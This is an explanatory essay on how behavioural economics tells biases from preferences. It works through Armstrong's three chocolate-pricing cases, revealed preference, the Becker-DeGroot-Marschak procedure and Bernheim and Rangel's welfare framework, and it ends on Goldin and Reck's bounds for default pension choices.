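# Bias or preference? How behavioural economics classifies anchoring, framing and present bias

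## Preference, choice and the question of mistakes

Behavioural economics studies how people actually choose, especially how their choices regularly depart from the standard economic model. In that model, each person has one stable ranking of outcomes and picks the highest-ranked option available. But people pay more for a good after hearing a high number, choose differently when the options are reworded, and take a small reward today over a larger one tomorrow. These choices may be mistakes, or they may reflect something people want that the model leaves out.

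Stuart Armstrong, who works on how machines might learn human values, raises the question in *Three anchorings* with three examples about selling chocolates. In the first, an experimenter asks people to think of the last two digits of their social security number, then asks whether they would pay that amount for some chocolates, and finally how much they would really pay. People with higher digits name higher prices. The second example has no numbers, but one seller is ordinarily polite and the other is very rude. People will pay the polite seller more. In the third, the chocolates are sold in the same way, but one batch is delicious and the other is disgusting, and people will pay more for the delicious batch.

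In each case, one detail changes and the price changes with it. Armstrong expects almost everyone to call the effect of the number a bias, since nobody argues that people truly value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. He expects almost nobody to call the effect of taste a bias, because "taste" is close to being another word for preference. He expects people to disagree about the rude seller, because bad manners don't change the chocolate but many people think it reasonable to care whom they buy from. These forecasts are easy to believe, but Armstrong polled no one and did not run the experiment with the sellers. If they are right, people sort the cases by something other than the prices, because a record showing only that one detail changed and the price rose would look the same in all three.

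### Reading preferences from choices

Economists use a standard method called revealed preference to infer what people want from what they choose. It began with Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and so remove "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". In the simplest version, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), if a person picks X from a set of options that also contains Y, the economist records X as at least as good as Y for that person. If the person also never picks Y when X is available, the economist records X as strictly better. With enough choices on record, the economist should be able to rank the options.

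It emerges only under the conditions that Bernheim and Taubinsky list in *Behavioral Public Economics* (2018): people always choose what is best for them, their preferences are complete and transitive, and seemingly inconsequential features of the situation do not sway them.

Completeness means that for any two options, a person either ranks one above the other or holds them equal. This is already a demanding assumption, because someone who had to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda might have no ranking of the two.

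Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. A stamp collector violates it if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she owns A and will pay 10 cents for any swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer can swap her A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She then has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this the money pump, and it is the most famous argument that intransitive preferences are irrational. The argument assumes that she will keep paying for swaps however much she has already lost.

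The last condition, independence of irrelevant circumstances, can be stated exactly when the circumstance is what else is on the menu. If a person picks X when Y is available, they should never pick Y and reject X from another menu that contains both. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who is offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. She seems to contradict herself, preferring nothing to an apple in one case and an apple to nothing in the other. Her reason is that she doesn't want to be the guest who takes the last piece of fruit. The contradiction disappears when her options are described more fully, as "the last apple" in the first case and "an apple, with an orange left over" in the second.

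Economists can use a record of choices to test for completeness, transitivity and independence. These tests of consistency can't establish the remaining condition, that people choose what is best for them, because a person who made the same mistake every time would pass them all.

Some economists treat a preference as nothing more than a summary of choices. On that view no choice can go against a preference, so the question of mistakes never comes up. Others, along with many philosophers, treat preferences as states of mind that produce choices only in combination with beliefs. Picking one sweet over another may need little more than a liking, but picking a university course depends heavily on what the applicant believes it will lead to, and that belief can be false. Judging whether a choice was a mistake requires something besides the choice to compare it with, so "preference" here means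 a person's own ranking of outcomes, which a choice may or may not express.

### Expected utility

Where outcomes are uncertain, the standard model adds a rule for gambles. Give each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the person prefers it. Multiply each utility by the probability of that outcome, add up the products, and choose the act with the highest total:

EU(act) = Σ (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

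Choosing between gambles depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not just on how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

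People break this rule in many real situations, but a breach isn't necessarily a mistake. Breaches show that the theory predicts behaviour badly. Whether people ought to follow it is a separate question, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), covers four challenges to the claim that expected utility captures all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded values, goods with no common measure, probabilities too vague to put a single number on, and aversion to risk.

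The inference also fails in the other direction. If the walker misreads the forecast and puts the chance of rain at 0.1, leaving the umbrella seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 against 5. The walker follows the rule exactly but still makes a choice that a correct reading of the forecast would have ruled out.

### Anomaly, mistake, bias, error, frame

An *anomaly* is a systematic departure from the standard model that nobody has yet classified. If the model assumes that buyers care only about chocolate and money, the effects of the number and the rude seller are both anomalies. The effect of taste isn't, because the model allows for differences in taste.

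A *mistake* is a choice that serves the chooser's own aims worse than another available option. Douglas Bernheim, an economist at Stanford, gave a simple example in 2016. Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but misremembers, and thinks the yellow box holds bananas. She likes bananas better than apples and apples better than pears, so she takes the yellow box and ends up with the fruit she likes least. If she had looked again, she would have taken the red one. If Norma knew what was in the boxes and took the apples, an analyst who thinks pears make for a better life might disagree with her, but her choice would not be a mistake, because it serves her own aims.

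A *bias* is a process that produces mistakes in a predictable direction. Norma's lapse of memory is a single mistake, so it is not a bias. There would be a bias if high numbers regularly led buyers to pay more than the chocolates were worth to them, and low numbers led them to pass up chocolates they would have been glad to have. An effect's name does not show whether it is a bias in this sense. Economists call a strong pull towards immediate rewards "present bias" whether or not they think it leads people into mistakes.

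*Random error* is scatter with no consistent direction. A buyer who values some chocolates at $6 might say $5.50 on Monday and $6.40 on Tuesday. The scatter tends to cancel out when many such answers are averaged, but a bias remains. Theorists allowed for scatter early on. In *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) worked with models that give only the probability that a person will choose a given action.

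A *frame* is a feature of the situation that changes behaviour although, in the analyst's view, it does not change what the options are worth to the chooser. An *anchor* is a number that someone encounters before making a judgement or a valuation, and towards which the answer moves. It is a frame in this sense as long as buyers don't care about the number for its own sake. The weak point of the definition is its reliance on the analyst's view. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine Norman, who orders lunch a week ahead. Whether he chooses salad or a sandwich depends on whether he orders at one o'clock, just after eating, or at four, when he is hungry. If Norman cares only about the food, the hour is a frame. If he also cares about what he orders and when he orders it, there is no frame, and he acts on his true preferences both times. Bernheim and Taubinsky concede that virtually any behaviour can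 be described in either way, so analysts have to justify their classification with evidence other than choices. Redescribing the behaviour as a true preference seems sensible in the case of Erna's apple. In the case of the social security digits, the same reasoning implies that the buyer has a taste for prices near recently heard numbers, which hardly anyone will believe.

### Getting people to state a price

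The chocolate cases all depend on prices, so how experimenters get people to name those prices matters. A person's *willingness to pay* is the most they would give for a good, and their *willingness to accept* is the least they would take to part with it. Asking for these amounts directly can be misleading, because people who expect to haggle will start low when buying and high when selling.

The usual remedy is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, named after the three researchers who published it in 1964. The buyer states a price, and the experimenter then draws one at random. If the drawn price is at or below the stated price, the buyer gets the good and pays the *drawn* price. If it is higher, there is no sale. The stated price therefore affects whether a sale takes place, but not what the buyer pays.

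Suppose the chocolates are worth $6 to the buyer, and the experimenter draws one of ten slips marked $1 to $10. A buyer who states $6 gains $5 if the slip is marked $1, $4 if it is marked $2, and so on down to nothing at $6, for an average gain of $1.50. Stating $8 changes the result only at $7 and $8, where the buyer pays more than the chocolates are worth, so the average gain falls to $1.20. Stating $4 changes the result only at $5, where the buyer misses a $1 gain, and at $6, where there was nothing to gain, so the average falls to $1.40. No other statement ever does better than the true value, whatever numbers are on the slips. The same reasoning applies to sellers, who state the least they would take and receive the drawn price if it is at least that high.

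All this assumes that people understand the procedure. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tried to measure a preference that they already knew, and the measurement came out wrong. They attributed the error to subjects misunderstanding the game. Many apparently took it for an auction in which the winner pays their own bid, so that it makes sense to bid low. A buyer who thought this might state $4 for the $6 chocolates, and an economist who trusted the procedure would record a willingness to pay of $4. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result.

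Cason and Plott drew from it the wider warning that confusion about the procedure can produce data that look like an unusual preference. Such confusion might explain the well-known gap between what sellers demand for a good and what buyers offer for it, which many economists attribute to ownership changing what a thing is worth to its owner. *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary* tested this possibility by randomly making people buyers or sellers, using a version of the procedure with a list of prices, and identifying which subjects had understood it. It found that the gap does not depend on misunderstanding. Confusion therefore can't explain this anomaly away, and economists still have to decide whether what remains is a bias or a preference.

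### What hangs on the answer

The classification matters when one person acts on another's behalf. Bernheim mentions American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know that traffic comes from the right. He would pull such a visitor out of the path of a bus, and he would expect thanks rather than a complaint about overriding a preference. A helper should correct for a mistake but respect a preference, even one the helper doesn't share. Governments face the same choice when they tax cigarettes, alcohol and sugary drinks. They often defend these taxes by saying that the taxes discourage harmful behaviour, but this defence is much weaker if smokers and drinkers understand the consequences and are getting what they want.

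If the buyer in Armstrong's cases sends a shopper to get the chocolates, the shopper should certainly pay extra for the batch that tastes better, but not because the buyer's social security number ends in 94. If the buyer's low offer to the rude seller reflected a real dislike of dealing with rude people, the shopper ought to respect that, except that a buyer who sends someone else never has to meet the seller. Bernheim and Taubinsky treat this as a general problem. When people care about the experience of choosing as well as the outcome, their choices are a poor guide to what others should choose for them.

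A machine that learns what people want by watching them is in the shopper's position, which is why Armstrong raised the cases. He had argued earlier that observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational the person is. He hopes that people mostly agree about who is being irrational and when, so that their shared judgement could supply what the observations lack. Bernheim and Taubinsky would not accept that as a method for economists, writing that "I know it when I see it" is not a sound principle. But the obvious alternative, defining a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, is circular, because the economist would have to infer those preferences from choices already known to be free of mistakes.

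## What counts as evidence that a choice was a mistake

To avoid circular reasoning, economists have to identify mistakes without first knowing what the chooser wants. They have several tests for this, but each depends on an assumption that can fail, and the tests sometimes give different results, even for choices about chocolates.

### The premises that anomalies threaten

The usual way of judging whether a policy makes people better off rests on three premises, which Bernheim and Taubinsky spell out: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, a single coherent and stable set of preferences governs their judgements, and they choose what they judge best. If all three hold, an economist can tell whether Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich by finding out which she would choose.

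Confusion casts doubt on the first premise. A borrower who can't work out what a loan will cost seems a poor judge of whether to take it. Sensitivity to context casts doubt on the second or third premise, and it is often hard to tell which. If the price a buyer will pay for chocolates varies with her social security number, she may have no settled value for them, contrary to the second premise, or she may have one and fail to act on it, contrary to the third. It is similarly hard to tell whether someone who plans to eat salad but orders pizza at lunchtime has changed her ranking or failed to follow it.

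Bernheim keeps most of the first premise. He separates direct judgements, which concern outcomes people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, which concern the means to those outcomes. When Norma took the box of pears believing that it held bananas, her indirect judgement about the boxes was bad, but her direct judgement about fruit was fine. In his view, behavioural economists have found many bad indirect judgements and no bad direct ones. He gives up the second premise because he suspects that people often construct a preference only when they have to choose.

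Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine that Norma tries to pick the action x, from the set X of actions open to her, that maximises u(g(x)), where g gives the outcome of each action and u measures how good she judges that outcome to be. Anyone who thinks she chose badly must believe that she was wrong about her options (X), was wrong about what they lead to (g), failed to pick the best one by her own judgement, or values the wrong things (u). Bernheim and Taubinsky refuse to count wrong values as a mistake. They accept that people might fail to pick what they judge best, but this is hard to detect without knowing u. The pizza eater seems weak-willed if her morning plan shows what she really wants, but she may just care more about pleasure when the food is in front of her. This leaves errors about X and g.

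### Misunderstanding the options

Bernheim calls these errors *characterisation failure*. The person chooses based on a picture of the options or their consequences that conflicts with the information they have. This doesn't prove a mistake, because people can be right by accident. If Norma had liked pears better than apples, the yellow box would have been the right choice even without bananas in it. So Bernheim also requires that she would have picked a different available option in a setting where she wasn't confused. The definition avoids circularity because neither requirement refers to true preferences.

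Bernheim illustrates this with two investments. Asset A is $10 that grows by 6% a day, compounded daily, for 15 days. Asset B pays $24 after 15 days. They pay the same to within a few cents, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 23.97, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest will calculate 10 + 15 × 0.60 and think that A pays $19. Suppose Norman would pay up to $12 for A and up to $15 for B. The gap shows that the description affects him, but not which price is wrong, or whether either is. If Norman also fails a quiz on compound interest, there is good reason to trust his price for B over his price for A. If so, A is worth $15 to him, but he would turn it down at $14. The most he could lose through this kind of error is $3, the gap between his two prices.

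An analyst can sometimes tell that a choice was a mistake without testing what the chooser understood. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite research by Bhargava and colleagues at a large American firm where most employees chose health plans that were plainly worse than another plan on offer. Plans with a low deductible (the amount patients pay before the insurance starts to pay) often cost more in extra premiums than the lower deductible could ever save. To call these choices mistakes, the analyst has to assume only that the employees prefer more money to less. In most decisions, though, the better option depends on the person's preferences, which the analyst doesn't know.

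The test misleads when an analyst assumes a misunderstanding without showing that there was one. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found in 2009 that people bought less when a store posted prices with sales tax included than when it added the tax at the till. Bernheim points out that the researchers also surveyed shoppers leaving the store and found that they knew about the tax. It may still have slipped their minds at the shelf when it wasn't on the label, which would be a characterisation failure, but someone would have to show that it did. Another possible explanation is that seeing the tax on the label made them think about giving money to the government, which they disliked.

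Quizzes can also miss a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention evidence that many consumers who can calculate a price with tax still react too little to the tax when they shop.

### What better-informed people choose

Researchers can look at what people choose when they know more, instead of looking for confusion. They then have to assume that the information changes what people believe about the options but not what they want from them.

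Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, studied whether people were making a mistake when they chose light bulbs. A compact fluorescent bulb uses about a quarter of the electricity of an incandescent and lasts about eight times as long, which saves around $40 over its life. Yet in 2010, American households had put fluorescent bulbs in only 28% of the sockets that could take them. Either people didn't realise how much they would save, or they knew and disliked the bulbs anyway.

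In the experiment, 1,533 people from a nationally representative online panel chose between the two kinds of bulb at a range of relative prices, with real purchases at stake. A randomly selected group then received information about energy costs and bulb lifetimes, and everyone chose again. On average, the information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30. This is small compared with the $40 saving but large compared with the extra $2.90 that people had been willing to pay for it over an incandescent. At market prices, its share of purchases rose by about 12 percentage points.

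In Allcott and Taubinsky's model, a person buys the fluorescent bulb if v − b > p, where p is how much more the bulb costs, v is how much more it is really worth to the buyer, and b is the part of that value the buyer misses. If the information removes b without changing v, the amount someone will pay rises by exactly b. Information that works this way is a "pure nudge", and Allcott and Taubinsky admit that assuming it may be the greatest weakness of their approach. They tried to write the information so that nobody would feel pushed towards the efficient bulb, but they can't be sure they succeeded. Some bias may also have survived, for instance if people underrate savings spread over many years.

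Many participants still preferred incandescents by a wide margin after reading the information. Allcott and Taubinsky therefore conclude that ignorance and inattention could justify a subsidy of about $3 for the fluorescent bulb, but could not on their own justify a ban on incandescents.

They also tested information on shoppers in a large home improvement store, where it had no statistically significant effect on market share. The effect was probably no more than about 5 percentage points. The store may already have told its customers much of this, or people in a busy aisle may have taken less in. But an unchanged market share doesn't prove that nobody was making a mistake. Suppose the fluorescent bulb costs $4 more, and information raises the extra amount one buyer would pay for it from $3 to $5 and lowers another's from $5 to $3. Both buyers were wrong and both now switch, but the market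 share doesn't change.

The informed participants' preferences can largely stand in for everyone else's here. Participants were chosen at random to receive the information, so the informed group should have had much the same tastes as the others. The researchers could also compare people's choices with their own earlier ones. It is still unclear whether the information affected choices in some way other than by informing people.

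That question is much harder to answer when the informed people are experts. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) compared how experts and other people shop for headache remedies. In 2013 the pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 tablets of its own brand, with the same dose of the same active ingredient. The study matched purchase records from 2004 to 2011 for a panel of 125,114 American households to surveys that asked for people's occupations and tested whether they could name the active ingredients in five well-known brands. The average respondent got 59% of these right and pharmacists got 89%. Pharmacists bought the national brand 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer.

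Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than their knowledge of drugs, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared households that shopped at the same chain, in the same area and in the same quarter, and adjusted for income and other demographics. Households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or a physician still chose the store brand more often, by 15 percentage points. Among shoppers who could name every ingredient and thought store brands were as safe as name brands, occupation made little difference. This is good evidence that pharmacists' knowledge explains their choices, rather than their salaries or a general fondness for bargains.

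The same method gives a different result for food. Chefs buy more store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda than other people do, but across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. If people who cook for a living still pay for the brand, most of what others pay for it is probably not a mistake.

All this assumes, as Bronnenberg and colleagues state, that the true benefit of a brand, including any comfort people get from it, is the same for informed and uninformed buyers. That is reasonable if the benefit is headache relief, but people buy brands for other reasons too. In a story carried by the public radio station WJCT (2013), a reporter asked several buyers why they had the branded product at home. One man didn't want his wife to think he was cheap, and a woman said that Bayer reminded her of her grandmother. We can't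 tell from what pharmacists buy whether that memory is worth an extra $4.30 to her. A lawyer said he didn't want to spend the time working out which product to buy. He knew he was uninformed and had decided to stay that way, which may have been sensible for a couple of dollars.

If believing in Bayer aspirin makes it work better, teaching people what pharmacists know could reduce the relief they get from it. Experts can also make mistakes of their own, and Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that medical training might encourage hypochondria.

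Teaching people does not reliably improve their choices. In an experiment by Bernheim, Ambuehl and Lusardi, a course on compound interest improved participants' understanding and moved their valuations in the direction economists would hope for. On the whole, though, participants were no better off, because their behaviour had responded to the course's motivational parts, not its substance, and so changed indiscriminately.

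### Second thoughts

People sometimes reverse a choice when they think about it again. Taking the later judgement as the better guide is natural, but it assumes that reflection removes errors and adds none.

Regret alone is weak evidence that a choice was a mistake. The evidence is stronger when people say what they misunderstood and what they would otherwise have chosen. Bernheim imagines Norma opening the yellow box and finding pears. If she says only that she wishes she had picked the red box, she may have misunderstood something, or she may just feel differently now. If she says that she forgot there were pears inside and would otherwise have taken the red box, she has identified both the misunderstanding and the choice she would have made without it. People may also regret turning down a bet at terrible odds when it would have won, even though turning it down was right.

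Experimenters can prompt reflection by telling people that two of their choices conflict and asking them to reconsider, as some have done with choices between gambles. But participants may make their answers consistent because the experimenter seems to want that. If both original choices expressed something the person cared about, the new consistency is spurious. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that experiments can reduce this pressure, but that significant inconsistencies may then remain, so reflection won't always give the analyst a single answer to trust.

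### Practice and stakes

Another approach is to see whether the anomaly fades with experience. The economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis holds that people in an unfamiliar situation have to find out what they want through practice, feedback and real incentives. If he is right, an anomaly that fades as people gain experience was probably confusion, and one that persists is more likely to be a preference. For instance, buyers who mistake the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure for an auction should stop bidding low once they notice that they never pay their own bid.

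But people learn from experience only when it shows them their error. According to figures that Allcott and Taubinsky cite, about 70% of American consumers had at least one fluorescent bulb at home, yet information about the savings still changed what people would pay. One reason could be that an electricity bill covers the whole house for weeks at a time, so nobody sees what a single bulb saves. Similarly, a person who takes Bayer and feels better never learns that the cheaper tablet would have worked too, and can go on buying Bayer for decades.

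The test can also misclassify a preference as a mistake, because experience can change tastes. A child who hates dark chocolate at six and grows up to love it wasn't making a mistake.

### Reported well-being

If people say they would have been happier with something else, they may have chosen badly. Stutzer and Frey used this idea to study commuting. They suspected that people choose where to live without realising how a long commute will feel, and used reports of well-being to find out what those people would have chosen if they had known.

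Using people's reports of happiness to identify mistakes assumes that the reports cover everything people care about and weigh it as they would. Bernheim describes Norma at a party, where she says that wine would make her happier than soda but chooses soda because she has to drive home. She was using "happier" to mean something narrower than "better off", so her choice was not a mistake. In a stranger case from Bernheim and Taubinsky, Norma is a vegan who cooks vegetables in olive oil, although they taste better to her in butter. She is so forgetful that if she used butter one day, she would never remember it and would attribute the better taste to fresher vegetables. She knows that butter would give her a more pleasant experience without any guilt, but she still chooses the oil, and it would be odd to tell her that she is mistaken.

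Happiness ratings are also hard to interpret. Colostomy patients report being about as happy as everyone else, but many would pay large sums to have the operation reversed. Bernheim thinks they have probably come to use the middle of the scale for their new normal. In pilot surveys he ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 out of 7, though they often rated past times that low. He would still use such reports, together with other evidence, to infer what people would choose if they understood the consequences, but not as direct measurements of how well off they are.

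### Assuming the bias and working backwards

The most ambitious approach is to build a complete model of how preferences and biases together produce choices, fit it to observed choices, and then subtract the bias. Bernheim and Taubinsky call this *behavioural revealed preference*.

Kőszegi and Rabin modelled the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads a fair coin is "due" to land tails. In a simplified version, Norman can buy a bet that pays $10 if the next toss is heads. He will pay $5 at the start, but only $4 after a run of heads. If he doesn't mind small risks and doesn't care which side comes up, the price he will pay is $10 times the probability he assigns to heads, so his belief must have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. The coin is fair, so an economist would use 0.5 instead and conclude that the bet is still worth $5 to him. If he refuses it at $4.50, he makes a mistake that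 costs him 50 cents. Kőszegi and Rabin showed that economists can, in principle, recover a person's attitude to risk as well as the mistaken beliefs.

Whether Norman's prices show a mistake depends on what we assume about why he pays them. If he enjoys betting on a change after a run, he will pay the same prices and there is no mistake to subtract. Bernheim suggests checking this by renaming the two sides of the coin before every toss, without telling Norman which is which. He expects the prices would then stop following the earlier tosses. That would be useful evidence, but it would come from changing the situation and asking what Norman understood, not from his original choices.

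Even a model that predicts choices perfectly may not be enough to determine what people want. Bernheim gives an example in which two economists agree that each option has two scores, and that people discard the options below a threshold on the first score and choose the remaining option with the highest second score. One economist says the first score measures how good an option is and the second how eye-catching it is, so people choose the most eye-catching option that is good enough. The other says the first score measures how eye-catching an option is and the second how good it is, so people choose the best of the options they notice. The two economists predict the same choices but disagree about which ones are mistakes.

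An analyst can also defend any theory of what people want by inventing a strong enough bias. Suppose Norman never orders salad, and an economist claims that he really prefers it but habit always stops him from ordering it. If Norman wouldn't order salad under any circumstances, Bernheim sees no reason to believe the economist.

### The chocolates again

Applied to the cases in Bernheim's terms and by the other tests, Armstrong's three pairs of chocolates come out less neatly than intuition suggests.

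Taste is the easy case. A buyer who has tried both batches of chocolate knows what they are like, will stand by the choice on reflection, and will enjoy the delicious batch more. Only the comparison with experts might be a problem, because professional tasters could love a bitter batch that most people find disgusting. An analyst who used them as the benchmark would have to classify everyone else's preference as a mistake.

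Whether the buyer makes a mistake by offering the rude seller less depends on her reason. She has misunderstood her options if she thinks that rude people sell stale chocolates and has information showing that this seller's are fresh, but not if she doesn't want to reward bad manners. On reflection, some people would probably stand by the lower offer and others would decide that it was petty. A survey of how much buyers enjoyed the chocolates might suggest that the seller's manners should make no difference, but it would leave out the same sort of thing as in the vegan's case.

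Anchoring on a social security number is the hardest of the three cases to classify as a mistake under the test based on misunderstanding, even though it is supposed to be the clearest bias. The buyer can see the chocolates, and she knows how much money she is offering and that the number has nothing to do with what she is buying. Her price changes with the number, but unless she took it as a hint about quality or the usual price, there is no characterisation failure, and on Bernheim's definition neither the higher nor the lower price counts as a mistake.

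An economist could assume that the number biases the buyer's offer and then calculate what the chocolates are worth to her. Suppose that she would offer $27.40 after thinking of 94 and $18.40 after thinking of 04, and that her offer is a weighted average of the number and the chocolates' value to her. The offers differ by $9 and the numbers by 90, so the number has a weight of 0.1 and the chocolates must be worth $20 to her. But this calculation assumes that she has a true value and that the number moves her offer away from it. The economist could measure just as precisely how much the seller's rudeness lowers her offer, and still not know whether the lower offer was a mistake.

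Asking the buyer to reflect would probably work better. Most people would presumably want to remove the influence of their social security number if they learned it had affected the price they would pay. But they would then have to say what the chocolates are worth without that influence, and they might not know.

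## What choices still show when they depend on the frame

Some of a buyer's choices may stay the same whatever number she has just heard, even if she can't say what a chocolate bar is worth to her apart from that number. If she always buys the bar at 50p, an economist has evidence that it is worth at least 50p to her, even if her choices at £2 change with the number. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed using the choices that never reverse to judge whether people are better off.

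### Choices that never reverse

Ordinary revealed preference uses only the menu and what the person picked. Bernheim and Rangel also record the frame, so a choice situation is a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the frame. Offering a bar at £2 after a low number and offering it at £2 after a high number are different situations with the same options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed much the same notation in *(A, f)*.

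The analyst has to decide which details belong to the options and which to the frame. If every detail belonged to the options, no option would come up twice, and one choice would be no guide to the next. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. But if a woman hears the number 94 before choosing, the description "chosen by her after she heard 94" would no longer be true if someone else chose for her, so the number belongs to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere. Dalton and Ghosal (2010), for instance, argue in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* that frames matter for welfare even though people don't control them when they choose.

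An option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In symbols, x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any admitted situation (X, d) whose menu X contains both, where d is the frame and C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose. "Never" covers every menu and frame the analyst admits as evidence, so one choice of y when x is available is enough to remove the ranking. If the person's choices are all consistent, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

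P* can't form a cycle, as the stamp collector's preferences did. Suppose it ranked stamp A over B, B over C, and C over A, and she was offered all three. She couldn't choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. But she has to choose one, so at least one of the rankings must be false. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

If she takes A when all three stamps are on offer, for example, C is not unambiguously chosen over A, even if she takes C when those are the only two on offer. P* still ranks A over B and B over C, but it leaves A and C unranked. It is therefore not transitive, but a dealer couldn't use it to run a money pump on someone trading for her. The argument depends on knowing what she would take from all three. Salant and Rubinstein use a similar relation built only from choices between pairs. Their relation can rank more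 options but needs a further condition to rule out loops.

Bernheim and Rangel also show that any rule that ranks more pairs of options than P* must sometimes overrule the person's choices. If a rule ranks x above y and P* doesn't, then in some admitted situation the person chose y when x was available, and the rule implies that they should have chosen something else.

When P* leaves two options unranked, the person is not necessarily indifferent between them. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. His choices alone don't show whether taking nothing is best for him, as his choice from the full range suggests, or whether strawberry is best and thirty flavours were too many to think about.

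### The chocolate bar

Suppose the buyer will pay up to £1 for the bar after a low anchor and up to £3 after a high one. At 60p she buys it after either anchor, so by P* she is better off buying. At £3.50 she refuses it after either anchor, so by P* she is better off keeping her money. At £2 she buys it only after the high anchor, so P* does not rank buying against keeping her money.

Bernheim takes such a record to show that the bar is worth at least £1 to her and at most £3. If a shop that charges 60p runs out, she loses at least 40p and at most £2.40. A friend shopping for her should buy the bar at 60p but not at £3.50. At £2, the friend needs some other way to decide.

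The calculation treats the person as though she were a different self under each anchor, and counts a change as an improvement only if every self would choose it. Bernheim and Rangel show that this is legitimate when the person chooses consistently at any fixed anchor, a pattern known as coherent arbitrariness. In that case, many of her choices may be the same under every anchor. If the buyer would take two bars over one at the same price after seeing any number, then two bars are better for her than one, even if the amount she would pay for either changes with the anchor.

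The range also depends on which anchors the economist has tried. An even lower number might bring her price down to 70p, and the economist would then have to widen the range. But if no number moved her price outside £1.95 to £2.05, the economist could treat the bar as worth about £2 and ignore the anomaly.

### Discarding a frame

An economist can give the bar a single value again by discarding the buyer's choices from one frame, but the same record of choices then supports different conclusions about her mistake, depending on which frame is discarded. Without her choices after the high anchor, the bar is worth £1 to her, and buying it at £2 is a mistake that costs her £1. Without her choices after the low anchor, the bar is worth £3 to her, and refusing it at £2 is a mistake that costs her £1.

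Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard choices but want them to state their reasons. Bernheim later relied on characterisation failure, which means that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose the high number looked like a shop price, and the buyer now says that such bars usually cost £4, although she has often seen them at £1.50. That is a reason to discard her high price. But she may have taken the low number as a hint too, so the economist also has to check what she believed when she named £1. If the numbers were social security digits instead, they probably wouldn't change her understanding of the bar, and the economist would have no grounds for keeping one price over the other.

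Suppose she would pay £1.80 if she heard no number first. To treat that price alone as her true value, the economist has to show that hearing a number distorted her judgement and that nothing distorted it when she heard none. Without evidence of both, the economist has no reason to favour £1.80 over the other prices between £1 and £3.

Bernheim gives an example where the evidence is good enough to discard a choice. Norma has just taken a physics test, and will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes. When asked, she says she passed 70% of her past science tests, but she passed 90%. Once reminded, she will pay up to $80. If further questions turn up no other errors, the economist can discard the $60 price because it rests on a false memory, and keep the $80 price. If she had turned down the security at $70, she would have given up $10 of value. The economist doesn't need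 to know her true chance of passing, or whether she would enjoy the money more after passing or failing.

Sometimes an economist has to discard the choices a person makes under every ordinary frame. Norman knows little about finance. On his own he saves nothing for retirement, but after seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships he saves 10% of his income. He misunderstands his options both times. Bernheim would look instead at what Norman chooses after working through the decision with an adviser who explains the consequences without recommending an option. If he then saves 8%, and would pick 10% over nothing if those were the only choices, the advertisements leave him better off, although he learned nothing from them. This approach depends on finding an adviser who can explain pensions without steering people.

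### When each person chooses only once

To apply P* to one person, an economist has to know what that person would do in several frames, but most records show each person choosing once, in one frame. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out how much a whole population's choices can show instead.

Suppose an employer offers pension plans A and B, and anyone who does nothing gets the default. When A is the default, 80% of employees end up in A. When B is the default, 30% do. Goldin and Reck infer that this 30% would take A either way, because they chose it against the default. Similarly, the 20% who took B when A was the default would take B either way. Among these consistent choosers, 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 60% prefer A. The remaining 50% of employees take whichever plan is the default. They could all prefer B or all prefer A, so the share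 of all employees who prefer A lies between 30% and 80%.

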